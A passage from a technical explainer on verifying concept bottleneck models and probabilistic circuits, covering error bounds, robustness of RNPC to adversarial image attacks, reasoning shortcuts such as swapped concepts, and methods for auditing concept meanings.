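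Let t be a condition such as "A = 0 and C = 1", and suppose the circuit proves that f never predicts class y when t holds. Take an image whose true concepts satisfy t. If the encoder reads every concept in t correctly, the reported values satisfy t as well, and the proof excludes y. The model can therefore predict y only if the encoder misreads at least one concept in t. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

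P(the true concepts satisfy t and the model predicts y) ≤ the sum of the error rates of the concepts in t.

We call this the transfer rule. Concepts outside t do not appear in it, because the proof holds whatever values they take. The same argument works for "always" rules.

The rule "never refer a lesion that is symmetric and uniform in colour" mentions A and C. If the encoder misreads A in 5% of lesions and C in 10%, the model breaks the rule in at most 15% of all cases. The error rate for B, the irregular border, does not affect this bound.

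A clinic would probably ask how often the model refers a lesion that really is symmetric and uniform in colour. If 30% of lesions are asymmetric, 60% are uniform in colour, and the two features are independent, such lesions make up 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the total. The model refers at most 0.15/0.42 = 35.7% of them, even in the worst case, where every misreading of A or C falls on one of these lesions.

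Measuring the error rates on those lesions alone gives a tighter bound. If the encoder misreads A in 4% of them and C in 8%, the model refers at most 12% of them, or about 5% of all lesions. The only errors that count here are detecting asymmetry in a symmetric lesion and missing uniform colour.

The transfer rule does not require the errors to be independent, which matters because a blurred photograph can make several concepts hard to read at once. With rates of 4% and 8%, the encoder misreads at least one of the two concepts in 8% of these lesions if the errors coincide as often as possible, in 11.7% if they are independent, and in 12% if they never coincide.

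### What the bound adds to a test

The true failure rate is often well below the bound, because a misreading breaks the rule only if f refers the resulting row. Suppose the encoder reports an irregular border in 40% of the symmetric, uniformly coloured lesions, and all errors are independent. With weights of 0.04 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.92 for C, the compiled circuit then gives an exact failure rate of 0.049, less than half the bound of 0.12.

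An engineer with enough labelled lesions could also count how many of the symmetric, uniformly coloured ones the model refers. This is more direct, but the result depends on the other concepts in the sample. In a clinic where the encoder predicts an irregular border in 80% of these lesions, the failure rate would rise from 4.9% to 9.4%. The 12% bound would still hold as long as the two error rates stayed the same. It would also hold for any new task predictor that passes the same circuit check, so retraining f alone would not require new labels.

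The encoder can also abstain on a concept when its prediction is uncertain. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues run the encoder repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and treat a concept as unknown if its predictions vary too much. Their method does not use a compiled circuit, but it can be combined with one. The engineer can leave unknown concepts unset in the circuit and accept a class only if every way of filling them in gives that class. An abstention then can't break a verified rule, so only wrong values count towards the bound. However, a person must decide more of the cases.

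Abstention helps only if uncertainty is a good sign of error. In experiments by Nahiduzzaman and colleagues, two earlier methods that account for uncertainty were less reliable on average than a related method that ignores it.

### Rules about rare cases

The transfer rule becomes useless when its condition is rare. Suppose symmetric, uniformly coloured lesions made up only 1% of all lesions, while the overall error rates stayed at 5% and 10%. The bound within these lesions would be (0.05 + 0.10)/0.01, or 1,500%, which excludes nothing. In general, overall error rates give a useful bound only if the condition is more common than the sum of those rates.

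High accuracy on a rare concept can be especially misleading. If 2% of photographed birds have a certain wing pattern, an encoder that never detects the pattern is still 98% accurate on it. But it misses the pattern on every bird that has it, so a rule that starts "if the bird has this pattern" guarantees nothing about how those birds are classified.

Longer conditions usually have weaker bounds because they are rarer and contain more concepts to misread. Suppose each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, and has an error rate of 1%. A condition with three concepts then has a bound of 3%/0.125 = 24%. With four concepts the bound is 64%, and with five it is 160%.

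Measuring the error rate within the rare cases avoids this problem but requires many labels. If the encoder reads a concept correctly in all of 300 randomly chosen rare cases, the engineer can be about 95% confident that its error rate in such cases is below 1%. If only one lesion in a hundred satisfies the condition, finding 300 that do requires checking about 30,000 lesions. For rare but dangerous cases, deliberately collecting examples may be better than relying on a random test set.

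### How misreading affects the other checks

If f and g are equivalent and receive the same encoder's output, they give the same class for every image, even if the encoder misreads every concept. An engineer who rounds the weights of f and proves that the function is unchanged therefore needs no new data. If the encoder changes too, the two models can disagree only on images for which the two encoders report different concepts, and counting these images requires no labels.

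Equivalence under a domain constraint is less safe because misreading a concept can produce a combination of concept values that the constraint excludes, where the two predictors may disagree.

The direction of each concept's effect is also a property of f alone, and it shows which errors matter. Reporting asymmetry can never remove a referral, so a clinic that worries most about missed referrals could lower the encoder's threshold for reporting asymmetry from 0.5 to, say, 0.3. The circuit proofs would still hold because they cover all eight rows, but the clinic would have to remeasure the error rates.

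The distance to a changed decision also shows how many concepts the encoder would have to misread to change a single decision. If the reported row has distance k, the decision is the same as it would be for the true concepts unless the encoder misread at least k of them. A lesion reported with all three warning signs has distance 2, so a single misreading cannot have caused its referral.

The explanation for that referral may still be wrong. Suppose the lesion is uniform in colour but the encoder missed this. The model would have referred it anyway because of its asymmetry and irregular border. But "irregular border and non-uniform colour" is also a sufficient reason for the reported row, and it is false of the lesion.

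### Conditional queries about true or reported concepts

For a conditional query, an engineer also needs to know which concepts the probability distribution describes. Suppose A, B and C are independent and occur in 30%, 40% and 60% of cases, as before. Suppose also that the encoder misreads A in 5% of cases and C in 10%, whatever their true values, and always reads B correctly. The share of referred lesions that are uniform in colour then has three possible values.

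| Question | Distribution needed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would the share be if the encoder made no mistakes? | True concepts | 23.7% |
| What share does the encoder report as uniform? | Reported concepts | 23.0% |
| What share really is uniform? | Both together | 32.4% |

The first two answers are almost the same, but the third is much higher. The model tends to refer lesions that the encoder reports as non-uniform, and some of these are uniform lesions that the encoder misread, which account for about 11% of all referrals. A circuit fitted only to true concepts or only to reported ones cannot reveal this, however exact its calculations are. The engineer needs examples with both true and reported values to learn their joint distribution, or at least the error rates.

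The task predictor of a neural probabilistic circuit (NPC) is a circuit first fitted to annotated attributes. Joint training can change the circuit, but Chen and colleagues froze it in their experiments and adjusted only the encoder, which they found faster and more accurate. The circuit therefore continued to describe the annotated attributes, but the encoder's errors could change, so an engineer should measure them after the final stage of training.

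### Error bounds for neural probabilistic circuits

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a whole NPC. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a yes-or-no concept, it is the difference between the two probabilities. If ε_k is the average error for attribute k and ε_circuit is the error of the circuit's joint distribution, then

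error of the class probabilities ≤ ε₁ + … + ε_K + 2ε_circuit.

The proof compares the model with a hybrid that uses the true attribute probabilities but keeps the learned circuit. The model and the hybrid differ only in how much weight they give to each combination of attributes. The circuit's class probabilities add up to 1 for any combination, so the circuit cannot amplify this difference. The proof assumes the attributes are independent given the image, so the difference is at most the sum of the errors for the individual attributes.

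The hybrid differs from the true class probabilities only because of errors in the circuit. The factor of 2 arises because the circuit learns a joint distribution, while a prediction needs a conditional probability, which is the joint probability divided by the attribute frequency derived from the same distribution. Errors in these two quantities each contribute at most ε_circuit.

Like the transfer rule, this bound adds up errors across concepts. It covers all class probabilities instead of a single rule, but it includes every attribute and holds only if, as NPC assumes, the attributes are sufficient for the class and independent given the image.

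In the same paper, Chen and colleagues report the average attribute error of a related model with a similar encoder and a linear task predictor. Multiplying this error by the number of attributes gives a rough estimate of the bound: about 0.003 for traffic signs, 0.012 for pairs of digits, 0.31 for animals and 0.88 for faces. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative for signs and digits but nearly uninformative for faces, even before adding the circuit's error.

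They also checked whether correct predictions were based on correct attributes. For each correct prediction, they found the combination of attribute values that contributed most and compared it with the annotations. The two matched in nearly 100% of cases, except for the rule-built circuit on animals, where the rate was relatively low. This is more encouraging than the 27.1% in the medical study, but the test was lenient for faces and animals. For example, an animal can have several annotated colours, and any of them counted as a match.

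### Why the circuit cannot amplify an attack

In their 2025 paper on robustness, Chen and Zhao apply similar reasoning to attacked images, comparing an NPC's class probabilities for an image with those for a slightly altered version. Both use the same circuit, so its own error does not add to the difference. The class probabilities can change by no more than the sum of the changes in the attribute probabilities.

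One paper concludes that adding a probabilistic circuit does not reduce robustness. Its bound shows that the circuit cannot amplify a change in the encoder's output, but not that the circuit reduces one. A linear layer on soft concepts has no such limit, because a large weight can turn a small change in one concept into a large change in the score.

The argument uses only the fact that the class probabilities for each combination add up to 1, so it also applies to a compiled Boolean predictor that computes an exact referral probability, a case Chen and Zhao do not discuss. With concept probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6, the lesion circuit returns 0.592. If an attack lowers the first two by 0.1 each, the bound allows the result to change by at most 0.2. The result falls by 0.104, to 0.488, which is enough to reverse the referral. The bound guarantees that the decision stays the same only if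 it is smaller than the distance between the original result and the decision threshold.

### Correcting errors in the concepts

Chen and Zhao also propose a robust variant, RNPC, that can tolerate some misread attributes. It works like an error-correcting code, which protects a message sent over a noisy line. If every pair of valid messages differs in at least d symbols, the receiver can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, by choosing the nearest valid message.

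In RNPC, the valid messages are the attribute combinations that are common in the training data. Each belongs to its most probable class, and d is the smallest number of attributes by which two common combinations from different classes differ. The radius r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ is the number of misread attributes the model can tolerate. The neighbourhood of a class contains its common combinations and any uncommon ones within r changes of them. Neighbourhoods cannot overlap, because if a combination were within r changes of two classes, those classes would be at most 2r apart, which is less than d.

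An ordinary NPC handles each combination of concepts separately. If an attack makes the red of a no-entry sign look blue, probability shifts to "blue, circle, slash", for which the circuit gives "no entry" a low probability. RNPC first adds up the probability of each class's neighbourhood, then combines the total with the circuit's predictions for the common members of that class. If r is at least 1, "blue, circle, slash" counts towards "no entry".

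In one of Chen and Zhao's datasets, the task is to add three digits, but only ten combinations are allowed, including 6, 3, 7 and 1, 9, 0. Because d is 3, RNPC can tolerate one misread digit. Suppose an attack makes the encoder read 6, 3, 7 as 6, 3, 1. Ordinary addition gives 10, which is the answer for 1, 9, 0. But 6, 3, 7 is the only allowed combination that differs from 6, 3, 1 in just one digit, so RNPC favours the correct sum, 16.

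This correction would also make RNPC favour 16 when an image really showed 6, 3, 1, because it treats an unfamiliar combination as a misreading of a familiar one. That could be dangerous in medicine, where an unusual combination may indicate a rare disease.

This method cannot help with the lesion rule. A lesion with all three concepts is referred, but one with only B and C is not, so changing a single concept can change the decision. Therefore d = 1 and r = 0, and RNPC cannot tolerate any misread concepts. Excluding lesions with both an irregular border and uniform colour does not help, because a lesion with only an irregular border still differs in one concept from a lesion with none.

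Where r is larger, the transfer rule improves. If a model picks the nearest common combination, it can choose the wrong class only when the encoder misreads at least r + 1 attributes. The sum of the error rates is the average number of misreadings per image, so this happens in at most that sum divided by r + 1. With five digits, error rates of 1% each and r = 2, the bound is 5%/3, or about 1.7%. If the errors were independent, the actual rate would be only about 0.001%. (This extension is again a derivation, not a published result, and it assumes that the true combination is a common one.)

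### Tests on restricted datasets

Chen and Zhao tested RNPC on four datasets that they restricted to guarantee the necessary distances. The table also includes the unrestricted traffic signs and the lesion rule for comparison.

| Dataset | Attributes | Distance d | Misreadings absorbed | RNPC accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three digits | 3 | 3 | 1 | 99.37% |
| Five digits | 5 | 5 | 2 | 99.51% |
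| Generated faces | 8 | 4 | 1 | 99.95% |
| Traffic signs, merged classes | 4 | 3 | 1 | 99.49% |
| All traffic signs | 4 | 1 | 0 | not tested |
| Lesion rule | 3 | 1 | 0 | not tested |

The datasets are severely restricted. The five-digit dataset allows only 10 of the 100,000 possible combinations. For traffic signs, Chen and Zhao selected some of the original classes and merged them into four groups. One group contains all eight speed limits, so the model never has to distinguish a limit of 20 from a limit of 120.

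In the main experiment, the attacker knew the whole model and changed the pixels to make the encoder misread one chosen attribute. On five digits, with changes of up to 0.11 per pixel, the encoder's accuracy on the attacked digit fell to nearly zero. NPC's accuracy on the sum dropped below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. On the generated faces, NPC and RNPC performed almost equally well. On the digits and faces, both were more robust than an ordinary concept bottleneck model and the Deep Concept Reasoner.

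RNPC's advantage was clearest when at most r attributes were attacked. It beat the best of the other models by up to 45% with one of three digits attacked, and by 37% with two of five. When more digits were attacked, the advantage tended to shrink, as the theory predicts.

Chen and Zhao also varied the radius on the five-digit dataset. Accuracy under attack was highest at r = 2, the value given by the formula. At r = 5, every neighbourhood contains every combination, so the image no longer influences the answer, and accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack. Three of the ten allowed combinations add up to 26, so a model that always answered 26 would do about as well. No attack could change that model's answer, but the model would be useless, so robustness needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

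These results show resistance to particular attacks, and a stronger attack might do more damage. The attacks also targeted the attributes, whereas a real attacker might target the class directly. Chen and Zhao prove a far smaller upper bound for RNPC than for NPC, assuming that noise in the encoder limits how much its probabilities can change. However, NPC's actual error may be far below its bound, so the smaller bound does not prove that RNPC is more robust, and the experiments are better evidence that it is.

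### When one attack corrupts several concepts

On the traffic signs, RNPC did about as well as NPC, and their lead over the other models shrank as the attacks grew stronger. Attacking any one attribute sharply reduced the encoder's accuracy on others, although each attribute had its own network. Chen and Zhao suspect that the networks had learned to rely on features of other attributes. In this dataset, for example, diamond-shaped signs are always white, so a network may use the shape to recognise the colour. A single attack can then cause two or more misreadings, and RNPC can tolerate only one.

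The transfer rule remains valid when errors spread in this way, but the error rates must be measured on attacked images, because rates from ordinary photographs would understate the risk. If an attack makes the encoder misread a concept almost every time, the bound for any rule that mentions the concept rises to nearly 100%.

Chen and Zhao attacked a randomly chosen attribute in each training example and trained the encoder on both the original and the altered images. After this training, attacks on one attribute did much less damage to the others, and both NPC and RNPC outperformed the other models at every attack strength.

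They also suggest increasing d by adding attributes or repeating existing ones. New attributes require new annotations. Repeating an attribute raises d, but if the same network supplies both copies, any misreading will affect both. The repetition adds protection only if the second copy comes from another source, such as a separately trained network, a second photograph or a clinician.

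## When a learned concept means something other than its name

The transfer rule assumes that each concept keeps its intended meaning and that the encoder sometimes predicts it incorrectly. But an encoder can consistently use a concept to mean something else. The risk is greatest when the training images have class labels but few or no concept labels, because the encoder then learns any concept values that lead to the right class, whether or not they match the concepts' names.

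### Confusing pedestrians with red lights

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Engineers write this rule in advance, and the encoder learns only from images labelled "stop" or "go". Suppose it learns to output "pedestrian" for a red light and "red light" for a pedestrian.

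| Really there | Encoder reports | Action | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | yes |
| red light only | pedestrian only | stop | yes |
| pedestrian only | red light only | stop | yes |
| both | both | stop | yes |

The action is always right, so no test of the car's actions can reveal the swap.

In general, let c be the true concept values of an image, α(c) the values the encoder outputs, and β the correct map from concepts to the label. The model labels its training images correctly if β(α(c)) = β(c) for every combination c in the training data. A reasoning shortcut is an α that satisfies this condition but changes at least one combination. In the example, where p stands for a pedestrian and r for a red light, β(p, r) = p ∨ r and α(p, r) = (r, p).

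This rule has many other shortcuts. The encoder must classify "neither" correctly, because only that row leads to "go", but it can map each of the other three rows to any of those three. This gives 3³ = 27 possible encoders, of which 26 are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues illustrate one that outputs "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights and never outputs "pedestrian".

These shortcuts become dangerous under a different rule. Suppose an ambulance uses the same encoder and may pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. At a red light on an empty road, the swapped encoder predicts a pedestrian, so the ambulance waits. When there is a pedestrian but no red light, the encoder predicts no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on.

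*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated traffic scenes. Performance was measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Under the normal rules, DeepProbLog, a system that applies given rules to learned concepts, scored 0.80 on actions but 0.49 on the concepts. Under the emergency rules, its score on actions fell to 0.62.

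### Which verified properties survive

Marconato and colleagues warn that misunderstood concepts undermine formal verification. How much they undermine it depends on the shortcut. This second claim comes from a short derivation, not a published result.

Suppose a circuit proves that the task predictor f never predicts class y when condition t holds. For an image with true concepts c, the model predicts f(α(c)). If f(α(c)) = f(c) for every possible combination of concepts, the model predicts the same class as it would if the encoder labeled every concept correctly, so the proven property also holds for the real concepts. For example, the circuit proves that the car never drives on when there is a pedestrian. This holds for real pedestrians, even though the encoder labels each one as a red light. The transfer rule would give a very weak bound here, because the encoder gets both concepts wrong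 whenever only one is present.

This argument fails if the shortcut preserves the label only for combinations of concepts in the training data. Suppose that, in the training images, pedestrians appear only at red lights. The encoder can ignore pedestrians and mark both concepts as present whenever there is a red light. This gives the correct label for every training image. But when a pedestrian crosses without a red light, the encoder marks both concepts as absent and the car drives on, even though the proof about f is still valid. A test set from the same streets would not reveal the problem.

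The argument also fails if an engineer reuses the concepts in another rule. The ambulance's emergency rule provably never lets it drive on when the encoder reports a pedestrian, but the swap does not preserve this rule's output. An engineer therefore has to check the condition f(α(c)) = f(c) again for each new rule. The same problem arises when an engineer uses the concept encoder to help verify another network. If a second car must always stop for pedestrians, a swapped encoder makes the verifier check whether the car stops for red lights instead.

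Conditional queries can give wrong answers even if every label is right. Suppose 10% of images contain a pedestrian and 30% a red light, independently, and the car stops for either. It then stops in 37% of images. A red light is present in 0.3/0.37 = 81% of these stops, but a circuit fitted to swapped concepts, where "red light" means pedestrian and vice versa, gives 0.1/0.37 = 27%.

Explanations are unreliable for the same reason. At a red light on an empty road, the swapped encoder's explanation would be that the car stopped for a pedestrian. If a user removes "pedestrian" without adding "red light", neither concept is active and the car drives through the red light. When there is a pedestrian but no red light, both the swapped encoder and the one that merges the two concepts output only "red light". A user who correctly removes "red light" then makes the car drive at the pedestrian. An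 engineer who allows corrections should therefore require the user to confirm all the concepts behind a decision, not only the one that looks wrong.

### When the task predictor is learned too

Most concept bottleneck models have to learn the rule, so the encoder and the task predictor can both be wrong at once. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call this a joint reasoning shortcut in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*.

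The main example is to decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The encoder could output only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0), and the predictor could then compare the two outputs. If the training data contain no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one, the predictor can learn to subtract the second output from the first. This gives 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one and 0 for equal parities, which matches every training label. But it gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one, and the model gets all such pairs wrong.

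A model cannot learn which name belongs to each of its concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues allow some freedom in what counts as correct. A model has the intended semantics if its concepts match the true ones after some reordering and renaming of values, and if its predictor reverses these changes before applying the correct rule. An encoder that swaps pedestrians and red lights would count as correct if the predictor swapped them back. However, someone would still have to match each output to its real name before a circuit check on "pedestrian" would be meaningful.

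They prove that a model must have the intended semantics under the following conditions:

- each image determines its true concepts;
- the true concepts determine the label;
- no joint shortcut exists in which the encoder gives the same answer for all images with the same true concepts;
- the predictor never gains confidence by mixing two concept combinations that lead to different classes;
- the model fits the distribution of images and labels as well as possible.

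Identifiability guarantees that the data allow only one solution, apart from harmless renaming. It is hard to apply to medical images because a blurred photograph may not show whether a lesion's border is irregular, and two lesions with the same concepts may have different diagnoses.

The experiments agree with the theory. Adding two digits has no joint shortcuts if the model processes each digit separately, while the parity task and Clevr, a set of scenes with simple 3D objects, have many. The table shows F1 scores for a bottleneck model and for DeepProbLog, which was given the correct rules. Neither model was given concept labels.

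| Task | Model | Class | Concepts | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | Bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Parity of the sum | Bottleneck model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Parity of the sum | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 | rule given |
| Clevr | Bottleneck model | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Clevr | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | rule given |

On the parity task and Clevr, the models predicted most classes correctly but most concepts incorrectly. They tended to merge several true concepts into one, probably because a simpler solution is easier to learn.

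Bortolotti and colleagues then tried to correct the concepts on the parity task and Clevr. They trained models to reconstruct the image from its concepts, to use all concept values about equally often, or to give the same concepts for altered copies of an image (contrastive learning). They also trained the predictor on correct pairs of concepts and labels. On the parity task, none of these methods noticeably improved the accuracy of the concepts or the predictor beyond what concept labels achieved. Contrastive learning did stop the model from merging concepts, but a model can keep ten digits apart and still give them the wrong names. Results on Clevr were similar.

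### Counting shortcuts before training

Whether shortcuts exist depends on the rule and the training data, so engineers can look for them before training a network. The 2024 benchmark suite rsbench includes a tool for this called countrss. It generates a logical formula whose solutions are the possible encoders that label all the training data correctly, and a model counter counts them. If the count is greater than one, at least one shortcut exists. An engineer could instead compile the formula into a d-DNNF circuit, which makes counting easy if the circuit is small.

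A hand calculation shows what the tool counts. Suppose there are three yes-or-no concepts, and each reported concept depends on a different true one. Each reported concept can copy the true value, reverse it, always be 0 or always be 1. There are 6 ways to pair the reported concepts with the true ones and 4³ = 64 ways to choose the behaviours, which gives 384 encoders. Suppose also that the training data contain every combination of concepts. If the label is "all three are present", only copying every concept always gives the right label, which leaves 6 encoders. If the label is "an odd number are present", it stays correct when none or any two of the concepts are reversed, so each pairing allows four choices, which leaves 24. Bortolotti and colleagues report the same counts, each of which includes the correct encoder.

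With only one training example, the count for the "odd number" rule rises to 192. For the "all three" rule, it rises to 48 if the example is positive and 336 if it is negative. The lesion rule has 6 such encoders when the data are complete, because asymmetry, an irregular border and non-uniform colour are interchangeable in the rule. An encoder trained only on referrals could therefore output "asymmetry" whenever the colour is non-uniform.

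Learning the predictor allows many more shortcuts. For the parity task with four digits, Bortolotti and colleagues count 63 shortcuts if the rule is known and about 111,000 joint shortcuts if it is learned. (They give the range as 0 to 4, but a hand count shows that their figures fit the digits 0 to 3.) Most of these joint shortcuts differ only in how the predictor handles digit values that the encoder never outputs. Counting each group of such variants as one shortcut leaves about 127. The variants still matter for verification because a circuit check covers every row and may return a counterexample that the encoder can never produce.

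*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses answer set programming, in which a solver lists the solutions of a logic program. Each encoder output is an unknown that needs a concept label, and each training fact is a constraint. The solver searches for labellings other than the intended one that satisfy every constraint. If there are none, the task has no shortcuts.

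In the paper's example, four outputs should mean the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The training data show only that the first and last digits add up to 3, and that the middle two do as well. If each digit belongs to exactly one output, eight labellings satisfy these constraints. One is correct and the other seven are shortcuts. Fixing the second output as 1 forces the third to be 2, which leaves two labellings. Fixing the first output as 0 then leaves only the correct one.

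A quicker test would check only whether any two concepts can be swapped. Takemura and colleagues prove that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient to rule out other labellings. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the data show only that each is one more than the previous output, with 0 following 2. No two digits can be swapped, but the labellings 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also satisfy the constraints.

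In general, deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, and choosing the smallest set of labels that removes them from a list of candidates is NP-hard. In practice, each search took less than 0.6 seconds on eight rsbench tasks, with a limit of 10,000 solutions. The last column of the table shows how many outputs the method had to fix to remove all the shortcuts in the third column. It fixed one output at a time, choosing each to rule out a shortcut it had just found.

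| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts | Outputs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Digits 0 to 4, some sums | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Digits, even or odd pairs | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Digits, equations | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Geometric patterns | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| 3D objects | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| Dashcam images | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
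| Simulated traffic | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

The two failures are puzzling. Each step fixes a new output, and fixing all of them leaves only the correct labelling, so the method should need at most 8 steps for the 3D objects and 21 for the simulated traffic. It still failed with a limit of 100 steps, which suggests a problem in the implementation or the encoding of these tasks. (Choosing outputs at random succeeded in 80% of runs on the 3D objects, after fixing about seven outputs.)

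Takemura and colleagues used only 2 to 8 artificial training samples for the tasks without digits, so the large counts there include some shortcuts that a full training set would rule out. A count of zero would still be zero with more data. Their theory mostly assumes that each output has its own concept, which excludes encoders that merge concepts. Trained models often merge them, so an engineer should use the count without this assumption. For example, the second digit task has no one-to-one shortcuts, but an encoder can still satisfy its constraints by reading both 2 and 4 as 3, and 3 as 2.

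### What a few concept labels can fix

Engineers might avoid most shortcuts by labelling some of the concepts. In the car example, one labelled image with a pedestrian and no red light reduces the possible encoders from 27 to 9, if the encoder treats all such images alike. Adding a labelled image with only a red light reduces them to 3, and adding one with both leaves only the correct encoder.

Takemura and colleagues prove that identifying the correct labelling takes at least log_r(k + 1) questions of the form "what does this output mean?", where k is the number of one-to-one shortcuts and r is the number of concept labels. It never takes more questions than there are outputs whose meaning is in doubt. In their four-digit example, the lower limit is log₄ 8 = 1.5, and two questions are enough.

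Training on another rule can also help. If the encoder must produce the right action under both the car's normal rule and the ambulance's emergency rule, it has to recognise pedestrians correctly. It can still be wrong about red lights, but only in images with pedestrians, because a pedestrian determines the action under both rules. This leaves 4 possible encoders instead of 27. Three of the 4 are shortcuts, which cannot change the action under either rule but could still produce false explanations.

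Experiments with partial concept labels gave mixed results. In rsbench, Bortolotti and colleagues compared bottleneck models that were given a few concept labels with DeepProbLog, which had the correct rules but no concept labels.

| Task | Concept labels for the bottleneck model | Concept F1, bottleneck model | Concept F1, DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of even or odd digits | 100 examples, four of the ten digits | 0.44 | 0.06 |
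| Geometric patterns | 20 examples, one colour and two shapes | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Simulated traffic | about 700 examples, nine concepts | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The labels probably account for much of the improvement, though the models also differ in other ways. But a concept F1 of about 0.6 is far too low for a safety claim about the real concepts. The later experiments also tested a harder case, the parity task without pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one. Labelling two of the ten digits had no measurable benefit there, and the concept F1 stayed at 0.07.

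Labelling every concept solves only the part of the problem that lies in the encoder. Bortolotti and colleagues used the same task to test a bottleneck model on the kind of pair that was missing.

| Concepts labelled | Predictor trained on correct rule | Class F1, familiar pairs | Class F1, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| none | yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| all | no | 0.97 | 0.40 |
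| all | yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A circuit can reveal failures like the one in the third row. Once the encoder recognises the digits, an engineer can compile the predictor into a circuit and check the rule "if exactly one digit is odd, the sum is odd". The check would return an even digit followed by an odd one as a counterexample, even though no such pair appears in the training data. In the first two rows, the same check would be meaningless because the concepts do not represent digits.

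### Leakage through the bottleneck

Leakage can occur even when every concept has the right meaning. Suppose an encoder gives "irregular border" a value of 0.9 if a lesion with an irregular border is malignant and 0.7 if it is benign. Both values round to 1, so the concept is correct in both cases. But a task predictor that refers lesions with a value above 0.8 is using the diagnosis encoded in the value rather than whether the border is irregular.

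Distinguishing 200 bird species takes less than 8 bits, so an encoder could pass the species to the predictor through 8 of the 112 bird attributes by using two slightly different values for "present" and two for "absent". Rounding would still give the correct value for every attribute. Restricting the predictor to named concepts therefore doesn't by itself restrict what information it receives.

Parisini and colleagues (2025) described a mismatch between concepts and their names, which suggests that this happens in practice. Leakage may also explain why the logic-gate predictor of Vemuri and colleagues (2026) worked better with estimated concepts than with annotated ones, though there are other possible explanations. The parity experiments are separate evidence that a bottleneck does not enforce the concepts' intended meaning, since several models scored 0.94 or more on the class with a concept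 F1 of 0.07.

With hard concepts, the predictor receives the same input whether a concept's score is 0.7 or 0.9. The compiled circuit therefore describes everything the predictor does with the concepts, which is why the proofs require hard concepts.

Hard concepts can still leak information through their pattern of zeros and ones. An encoder could use eight of the 112 attributes as a code for the species. If the code matched the true values half the time and the other attributes were all correct, the average error would be 4/112, or 3.6%. Koh and colleagues measured an average attribute error of about 3%. High average accuracy therefore cannot rule out such a code, though this doesn't suggest that their model used one. Measuring each attribute's accuracy separately would make the error easy to see, because those eight attributes would be right only half the time.

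A missing concept can cause this mismatch in the encoder. Suppose some malignant lesions are recognisable only by their size, which is not one of the three lesion concepts. If the model learns to predict concepts and referrals together, it can improve its referrals by predicting non-uniform colour for large lesions. "Uniform colour" then means "uniform in colour and not large". The circuit proof that the model never refers a symmetric lesion of uniform colour remains valid for the learned concepts, but the model may refer a large lesion that really is symmetric and uniform in colour.

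Training the encoder only on concept labels, and then freezing it while the predictor learns, removes this incentive. The encoder can still pick up features that happen to accompany a concept in the training images. If most lesions of non-uniform colour are large, it may learn to use size as a sign of non-uniform colour.

### Auditing the concepts

An engineer can look for these problems by combining several tests, none of which proves that the concepts are correct. The procedure below draws on published methods, but nobody seems to have evaluated it as a whole.

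The audit starts with held-out images that people have labelled with concepts. For each concept, the engineer measures how often the encoder misses it and how often the encoder reports it when it is absent. A confusion matrix of true and reported concept combinations shows whether the encoder swaps or merges concepts. Concept collapse, the measure of merging in rsbench, is one minus the share of combinations that the encoder ever reports. In the car example, an encoder that never reports a pedestrian uses only two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. An encoder that swaps the two concepts still uses all four, so its collapse is 0 and the engineer needs the matrix to detect the swap.

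If the matrix shows a clean swap, the engineer can rename the outputs and repeat the circuit checks with the right names. A merged concept has lost information, so the encoder needs retraining. Comparing against held-out labels doesn't reveal leakage in soft values, because rounding hides it. The engineer can detect this leakage by testing whether the unrounded values still predict the class among images with the same true concepts but different classes.

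Testing against held-out labels also misses confusions between concepts that always occur together in the sample. If every pedestrian is standing at a red light, and every red light has a pedestrian, an encoder that swaps the two concepts still gets a perfect score. The next test therefore uses rare combinations, such as a pedestrian without a red light. If the encoder misreads a concept in 10% of such images, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one error. Simulated images help where real ones are scarce, but the encoder may process them differently from photographs.

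A set of 112 concepts has 6,216 pairs, too many to test thoroughly, but the compiled circuit can show which to test first. Two concepts X and Y are interchangeable if f[X=1, Y=0] and f[X=0, Y=1] are the same function, which an OBDD can check quickly. Class labels alone cannot distinguish such concepts, so testing them requires images in which only one is present. In the lesion rule, asymmetry and an irregular border are interchangeable. The engineer should also compare f[X=1, Y=1] with f[X=0, Y=0], which shows that asymmetry and uniform colour are interchangeable if both are reversed. This search misses longer cycles, like the one with three digits, and confusions that are possible only because the training data are incomplete.

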